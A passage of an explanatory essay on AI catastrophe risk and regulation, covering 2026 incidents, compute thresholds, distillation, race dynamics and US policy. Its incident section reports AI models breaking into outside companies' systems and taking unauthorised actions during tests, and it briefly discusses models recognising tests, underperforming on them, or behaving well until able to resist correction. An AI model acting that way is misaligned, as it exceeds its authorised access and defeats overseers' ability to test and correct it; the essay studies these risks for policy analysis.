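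Uuk and colleagues recommend spending more on realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting. They also warn regulators against taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence. Their findings therefore support the kind of process rules Casper and colleagues propose more than they support a halt to development.

### The incidents of 2026

Some of the missing evidence from outside the laboratory came from unintended incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, which Scribner identifies as the AI model host Hugging Face. Just over a week later, Anthropic announced that during cybersecurity tests its Claude models had left a test environment that was meant to be isolated and entered the systems of three real organisations (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity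 Testing After Claude Incidents* attributes the models' internet access to a configuration error in an outside company's test environment.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. This time the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to a later article by Nolan (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of such models and briefly stopped its own tests. Both companies resumed work after adding safeguards.

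These cases are relevant to different parts of the argument about loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of ability, since the models got into a real company's systems, not simulated ones. Anthropic's three cases show how an ordinary human mistake can remove a barrier that a safety plan relies on. The British case is more informative about behaviour, because the model was allowed to use the internet and still did things nobody had authorised. Anthropic concluded that the incidents had exposed weaknesses in its models' alignment as well as in its security.

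None of these incidents was a catastrophe or came close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in California's law. They also weren't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because the companies could still stop their models. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan quotes an expert named Gan, who says that people who give an AI system a goal and let it choose the means should not be surprised if it oversteps. On that reading, the models were badly supervised, but they were doing the job they had been given and not trying to escape. A much more capable system could do great harm in the same way.

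How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely such break-ins are in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that is not. If they are twice as likely, someone who began at 1% should move to about 2%, and someone who began at 10% to about 18%. A sceptic who expected careless testing to cause break-ins in either world should barely move. People may therefore disagree as much after the incidents as before, unless they said beforehand what they expected to see.

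### Would a clear warning come first?

Waiting is much safer if a small disaster is likely to come before a large one. There is some reason to expect this because, according to the Google DeepMind paper, AI abilities do not usually make large sudden jumps as long as the inputs to development grow steadily. Researchers should therefore be able to foresee a risk before it becomes real. But the paper also acknowledges that overall progress may accelerate, and in that case researchers would have this foresight only if safety research sped up too.

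Years without a disaster are less reassuring than Acemoglu and Lensman's model suggests. In the model, a disaster can strike at any time, so 20 years without one reduce its probability from 20% to 8.4%. But if a disaster becomes possible only once AI reaches a certain level of ability, the years before that point provide no evidence about the risk, and the probability stays at 20%. A system that could recognise tests might also behave well until it was able to resist correction. Uuk and colleagues add that in the most severe cases, people might be unable to detect the first incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

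A warning also has to lead to action. Suppose that there is an 80% chance of a clear warning before a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that governments would then respond well enough to prevent it. Waiting for the warning would prevent 40% of catastrophes:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A 1% risk would fall only to 0.6%. Both inputs are invented, but the events of 2026 give some idea of the second. The incidents prompted calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch". OpenAI and Anthropic asked for rules that would apply to everyone, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* points out that they carried on with development in the meantime. In September the United States still had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Scribner notes that a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, which limits how long a voluntary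 pause can last.

The warnings were also slow to reach the public. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, dates the Anthropic break-ins to between April and July, and the company announced them on 30 July. Legislation takes even longer. If a law took two years to pass and take effect, and the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, the law would apply to agents that could complete tasks about eleven times as long as the agents that prompted it could.

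## Why is it hard to write rules for capabilities that do not yet exist?

Legislators who decide to act before a disaster face what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

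The evidence dilemma is about acting on too little knowledge. Collingridge also warned that by the time a government has the evidence, it may no longer have the power to act on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges how reversible each one is. Four are reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies. Six would be difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and the spread of AI chips to places that no government tracks. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods. These are one researcher's judgements, but a training method cannot be withdrawn once it is widely known.

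Collingridge's remedy was to proceed by trial and error, in steps small enough that people could learn from mistakes and correct them easily. This works for diagnostic software that a hospital can switch off, but much less well for a model that anyone can download.

A related difficulty, the pacing problem, is that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology "changes exponentially" while legal systems "change incrementally". For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk systems missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard appeared in October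 2026. By then the EU had amended the Act, partly because the standards were late, and the Act will not apply in full until August 2028.

### Naming an ability and testing for it

A law has to define what it covers. If a law banned superintelligence, a court would have to decide which intellectual tasks count and how far a system must surpass humans at them, and no agreed test exists. The definition could also exclude dangerous systems. A system that was superhuman at hacking and virology but bad at writing novels might not qualify, even though it could help someone kill millions of people.

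*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition does not need updating as models improve, but it covers the leading models whether or not they are dangerous. It would also leave out models a year behind the leaders, even if those models were already dangerous.

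Barnett defines danger directly, calling a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially help to develop another model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. This definition is closer to what people fear, but an official who applied it would have to predict how other people might later modify the model.

Even a clear definition needs a test, and testers usually learn what a model can do only after it exists. The same recital of the AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing harder. Many developers have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, but Mengesha and colleagues note that these thresholds differ substantially between companies and that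 nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

### Danger before release

Product safety law often takes effect when a product reaches customers, but an AI model can do harm before then. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during the company's own tests. A developer might also never release its most capable model and use it only to speed up its own research, in which case a law that took effect at release would never cover that model.

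The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes some exceptions, including a duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's size threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, says a developer would probably know this a few weeks before the main training run. The notice is of limited use for judging risk because there is no model to examine at that stage. An inspection after training would reveal more, but the model would already exist by then.

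Barnett thinks it is too late to regulate the most dangerous models after they have been trained. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The top downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, so a company that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copy remained. Barnett therefore wants governments to control training. This would avoid the problem of deletion, but officials would have to decide which models were dangerous before anyone had built them.

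### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

Suppose that a law takes effect 18 months after a legislature passes it. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. During the wait, it would rise by

1.5 × 14 = 21 points

Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 21 points is more than two and a half times that difference. The EU published its rules for general-purpose models in July 2024 and could enforce them from August 2026. Almost 25 months passed between those dates, which at the same rate would mean a gain of about 29 points. But the index measures general ability, so legislators could not use it to predict whether that gain would include skill at designing a virus.

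Abilities also spread from the leading companies to everyone else. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking an open-weight model's best score and finding how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

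If a closed model showed a dangerous ability on the day a legislature passed a law against it, and an open-weight model matched it three months later, people could download the open-weight model for 15 months before the law took effect. The true lag between the two models may be longer, because Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Two models with equal overall scores can also differ in a particular dangerous skill. Still, a rule that restrains only the leading company may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months unless it also covers the developers that catch up, some of them in other countries.

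### Why legislators count calculations

The main attempt to get around these obstacles is the compute threshold. Legislators set a number of calculations, and special duties apply to any model whose training took more. The calculations are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A regulator can apply the rule without defining superintelligence or testing the model. Erben and colleagues add that developers can estimate the number before training, that outsiders can check it, and that it rises with the cost of training, so the duties fall on companies with a lot of money.

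For a typical language model, the estimate is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

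6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can also check a declared figure against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of full speed, the training would have taken about 67 days, which is plausible because such runs usually last two to four months.

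Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably chose this number to cover models that matched the most advanced ones of the time. The Commission puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, beyond the means of most universities and small firms. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10²⁶. No publicly known model had reached that figure when Biden signed the order, so it was aimed at the next generation of models.

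Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold difference in compute amounts to only about 17 months of growth.

Compute is a fairly good guide to which models lead the field. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), advances at the frontier come mainly from more compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period the paper covers, while technical improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. But compute is a poor guide to which developers' models have a given ability, because some developers needed up to 61 times as much of it as others to reach the same level. If one company first produced a dangerous ability with 10²⁶ FLOP, a much more efficient one might need only 1.6 × 10²⁴, well below both legal thresholds.

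### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount halves every eight months, a tenfold fall takes

log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 3.32 × 8 ≈ 27 months

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), as summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). More recent estimates suggest faster progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate could be higher still.

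| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 40 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP when a legislature passes a law will need about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the law comes into force 18 months later.

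All of these rates are uncertain. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. Studies also disagree about whether technical progress helps large or small models more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more. If that pattern continues, small developers will benefit less than the averages suggest, and a compute threshold will stay useful for longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

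Distillation can shrink a model much faster than these averages. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, which takes less compute than training the small model from scratch to the same standard. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a copy of a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below both thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for a frontier model. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, which is meant to close part of this gap. But a developer who copies a rival's model through its public interface has no record of the compute used on the rival's machines.

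Companies can also do more of the computing after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and a longer run can produce a better result. None of this computing counts towards a limit on training. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result took an enormous amount of it, only large data centres could produce that result, and governments could monitor those. Monitoring would be much harder if a few chips were enough.

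### Raise the threshold or lower it?

Some legislators want a training-compute threshold to identify the most advanced models, while others want it to identify every model with a dangerous ability. The first aim requires raising the threshold as training runs grow, and the second requires lowering it as the ability takes less compute to produce. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and the compute needed for the ability falls tenfold a year. After one year, the threshold would have to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP to cover every model that could have the ability, while the largest runs would use at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

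| Years later | Largest training run | Compute needed for the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 10²³ |

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would review it twice a year and raise the European figure to 10²⁶ now. One reason is the regulator's limited capacity. Their projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin.

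This approach makes sense for learning about new abilities where they are likely to appear first, but it does not stop them from spreading. In the example, a regulator who followed the largest training runs would be examining models above 10²⁷ FLOP after two years, while a developer with a thousandth of that compute could reproduce the original danger.

A compute threshold meant to ban an ability has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. Barnett considers an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a set size. He warns that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would then no longer work. He therefore thinks a lasting ban would also need restrictions on research, which are harder to enforce than limits on compute. A rough calculation shows how soon something similar could happen. One of the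 chips that Meta used can perform about 10²² operations in a year at ordinary efficiency. If training a model with some ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, that chip could do it in a year once the compute needed had fallen tenfold four times. That would take four years at Epoch AI's best guess and more than nine at the older rate, if either trend lasted that long.

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold as technology develops, but doing so takes political will. In April 2026, dozens of models were about to pass the threshold, and experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had still not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Frequent updates would also make it harder for companies to plan, since they want rules that stay the same for long enough to plan around.

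The threshold matters less in Europe than it would in a ban because exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. A company above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. Both routes correct mistakes, but they bring back the problem of measurement because someone must show what the model can do.

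### Spending and tested ability as alternatives

Some rules apply to companies instead of models. California's law, for example, adds heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A similar threshold could be based on what a company spends on AI research. It would cover models the company never released, and the company could not avoid it by dividing its work among several smaller models. Changes in training technique would also affect it less. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Ranking by training compute would put the older model first, whereas a threshold based on OpenAI's total spending would cover both.

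However, spending is a poor measure of the danger a small firm poses. A group that distilled a frontier model could spend far less than any sensible limit, while a rich company might spend billions on harmless products. Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI research. A spending rule is therefore most useful for finding the companies likely to develop a new ability first. Once that ability spreads, the rule would miss smaller developers, as a compute threshold would.

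*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow by regulating how companies divide their computing power. Under one proposal, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for secret work on better models. Another proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor can check a model's age without knowing what it can do. But nine months is a guess, and a model's age doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

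Rules based on a model's tested abilities track the danger more closely. One proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, would combine a model's scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming and compare the total with a reference model's. The rules would then cover a small, efficient model if it performed well enough. But the tests measure general ability, and a model can do well in mathematics without being able to help anyone build a weapon. A developer can also train a model specifically for the tests, or make it perform worse if a high score brings legal duties. Keeping the tests secret would make both harder.

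A law could also set a limit on risk itself. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best approach in principle and give as an example a ceiling of 1% existential risk a month. That is a very permissive limit, because over a year it would add up to

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

A stricter ceiling would still depend on probability estimates that experts cannot agree on. Lifland and colleagues concede that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such a subjective standard.

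*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats these measures as complementary. Ability is an imperfect guide to risk, and compute is a worse one, but compute is the easiest to measure. On this view, regulators should use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, but never as the only basis for deciding whether a company may go ahead. The exact number then matters less, but dangerous models below the threshold would still go untested unless somebody noticed them.

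### Can the law impose a duty without naming the danger?

Legislators have long regulated hazards they could not list. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. Parliament did not have to foresee every new machine or chemical, because the duty covered each one as soon as an employer introduced it. Other rules set a target, such as the American nuclear regulator's goal for the risk to people who live near a reactor, and let engineers work out how to meet it. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe as low as reasonably practicable. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks already has roughly this form.

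Such a duty avoids much of the problem of definition and does not go out of date when algorithms improve. It also places the work on the people who know most about the model. But there is no established good practice for controlling systems more capable than people, whereas a factory inspector can compare one employer with others and draw on records of past accidents. In the United States, employers' general duty also covers only "recognized" hazards, and similar wording for AI would exclude a danger that nobody in the industry had thought of.

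General duties also depend heavily on penalties imposed after something goes wrong. When a court fines one employer, others take more care. But no fine could match the damage from a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after extinction there would be no court to impose one. The weakness of outcome rules is that nobody has failure rates for a model that does not yet exist.

The approach therefore works best where good practice already exists, such as in protecting a model's files from theft, controlling which employees can access them, and investigating incidents. An inspector can judge whether a company has done these things without knowing what its next model will be able to do. But legislators would still need a threshold of compute, spending or ability to decide who must comply, because applying the rules to everyone who trains a model would burden students and small laboratories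 that pose no catastrophic risk.

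## Why do governments act on some rare catastrophes and hold back on AI?

The difficulty of writing rules explains only part of why governments hold back on regulating AI. Governments have paid for defences against asteroids for decades, although no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history. Yet they neglected pandemics, which have killed millions of people within living memory.

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that was between 40 and 90 metres wide and had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It could have destroyed a city, though not civilisation. By the end of January the chance of an impact had passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issued a formal notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and had fallen to 0.004% six days later.

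As astronomers measure an asteroid's orbit, the estimated chance of impact normally rises and then suddenly falls. Suppose the first measurements leave 100 equally likely paths, one of which hits the Earth. If later measurements rule out 68 of the harmless paths, the chance of impact rises from 1% to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. More measurements will then probably rule out the collision. Years of surveys and forecasting tournaments have not narrowed the estimates for AI in this way.

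NASA also had a clear task and a remedy it had tested. In 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks about as wide as the Earth. Four years later, NASA took on the task of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it has since done so. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, at a cost of about $325 million. No industry makes money from asteroids, so none had a reason to object. Even so, NASA missed a 2020 deadline for finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, having found fewer than half of them.

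Pandemics had a longer record and more warnings. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. A month later, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world. But the American government had never fully replaced the masks it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic, and Britain had planned for influenza instead of a virus like Covid-19. Governments have to keep spending on preparations because masks expire and trained staff need salaries every year, yet voters see very little for their money if the preparations work.

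Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Politicians therefore had little electoral reason to fund preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it saved about $15 in later damage.

| | Asteroids | Pandemics before 2020 | AI |
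|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid event | Comet hitting Jupiter | The 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola | Break-ins by AI models in 2026, far short of a catastrophe |
| Cause | An object with a measurable orbit | A virus nobody could identify in advance | Disputed |
| Remedy | Telescopes and a tested way to deflect an asteroid | Stockpiles, staff and monitoring, paid for every year | Disputed, and possibly costly to a profitable industry |
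| Responsible body | NASA | Health agencies with many other duties | No dedicated regulator in the United States |

### How people judge small probabilities

In laboratory gambles, people usually give small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula to the choices of 25 graduate students. A chance *p* of losing money affected their choices as if it were

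w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

This gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. If voters weighted a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe the same way, they would demand more protection than its expected loss justified.

The students had read the odds, whereas people usually learn about hazards by living with them. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description, 64% chose the sure loss. Others had to discover the odds by drawing sample results from each option, and only 28% of them chose it. They typically drew about 15 times in all. Anyone who drew seven times from the risky option had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss:

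0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

This may help explain why informed people react differently to AI. A researcher who reads about loss of control relies on descriptions of it, while a legislator who has used chatbots for years has seen no disaster. The experiment doesn't show which is right about AI, because nobody knows the true odds.

Attention also fades after a disaster. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans typically kept their flood insurance for only two to four years. And concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people thought it less valuable to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 250,000 than in a camp of 11,000. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combined several of these findings in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) to argue that the rarest and largest disasters get too little attention because nobody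 remembers one and the number of deaths is too large to feel real.

Like an AI catastrophe, a catastrophic asteroid strike is outside everyone's experience, but governments acted on asteroids anyway because doing so was cheap and hurt no one.

### Why each side races

Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American programme prevented 1,000 expected deaths spread evenly around the world, about 40 of them would be American. At $10 million per life, the programme would be worth $10 billion to the world but $400 million to a government that counted only its own citizens. A company that paid for the same work would keep an even smaller share of the benefit.

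Competition makes restraint harder still. Suppose two countries or companies, A and B, can each race to build more capable AI or hold back. If one gets ahead, it gains 4 and the other loses 4. Each side that races also adds to the risk of catastrophe, which counts as a loss of 3 for both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −7, B gets 1 |
| **A races** | A gets 1, B gets −7 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

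A does better by racing whether B holds back (1 instead of 0) or races (−6 instead of −7). B faces the same choice, so both race and get −6, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Scribner uses the term for AI companies that would all be safer if they slowed down together.

The result depends on how large each side thinks the danger is. If each racer subtracted 5 from both sides' payoffs instead of 3, a side that raced alone would get −1, and each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. If racing added no danger, the two sides would have nothing to negotiate. Two governments could therefore agree about the logic of the race and still choose differently because one believes the warnings and the other does not.

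Verification could change the outcome. Suppose that both sides agree to hold back, and that either will resume racing if it catches the other cheating. Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat before it gains a lead. Someone who cheats can then expect

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−6) = 1 − 7q

Keeping the agreement gives 0, so cheating is worse than complying if *q* is above one seventh, about 14%. On these invented numbers, even fairly poor inspections would deter cheating. But a side that is sure the other will cheat should race, because holding back would give it −7 + *q*, which is worse than the −6 from racing unless inspections never fail. Inspections can sustain an agreement between sides that expect each other to comply, but someone has to create that expectation.

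Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they would struggle to find a copied model or a secret improvement in training methods.

### China, money and the states

American leaders tend to describe AI as a race they intend to win. The White House's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" whose winner will set global standards. In the payoff table, that belief raises the value of getting ahead above 4. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

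Some of the people who want to slow AI down accept much of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The combination is awkward because the United States would be seeking China's cooperation while trying to keep it behind. It makes more sense if a secure lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken.

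The economic gains from AI are also easier to see than any reduction in risk. President Trump has said that AI and data centres drive development more than oil does, and complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. A slowdown would immediately cost companies investments they can name, while its benefits would be spread over everyone.

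Those companies and their investors can afford to argue their case. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a new political group, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Industry money also funds the other side, as when Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours stronger rules.

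Some opponents suspect that safety rules are meant to protect the leading companies from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Trump has raised nearly the opposite objection, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Both could be right about different rules, since paperwork burdens small companies most, while a strict limit on capabilities would hurt the leading companies most.

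Federal politicians are also divided over whether states may regulate AI. Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June 2026 order as building on it. The White House has also proposed a legislative framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. A national bill can lose support even among people who want regulation, because it might replace stronger rules in states such as California.

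### The American turn of 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration resisted most new restrictions until the spring of 2026. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

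Trump hesitated before making this change. He planned to sign an order on 21 May and had invited AI executives, but he withdrew it hours beforehand because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a new version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls this version scaled back and says that Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the first. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), however, calls the two nearly identical.

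Under the June order, developers may give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorize licensing or permitting requirements for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime.

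Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more forcefully by restricting foreigners' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Scribner reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take both offline. Mythos came back in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. The government had just renounced licensing, yet it had in effect decided when a company could sell its products. It used export controls, which needed no new law from Congress.

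In July, employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and by 29 July the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. This request was narrower than the call for a slowdown that news reports described. The signatories explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so in terms of the payoff table, they were asking for a higher *q*.

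Politicians were divided over the warnings from Anthropic researchers in early September. Senator Bernie Sanders called for senators to meet about the danger, and members of both parties promoted bills. Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Johnson thought the industry's fears were overstated and companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. He also signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

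That autumn Amodei published a first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic carried out the first step without waiting for its rivals, but the other two need governments. Amodei has since welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not let either side verify what the other was doing, because it would carry only what each chose to report.

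### The accord and the task force

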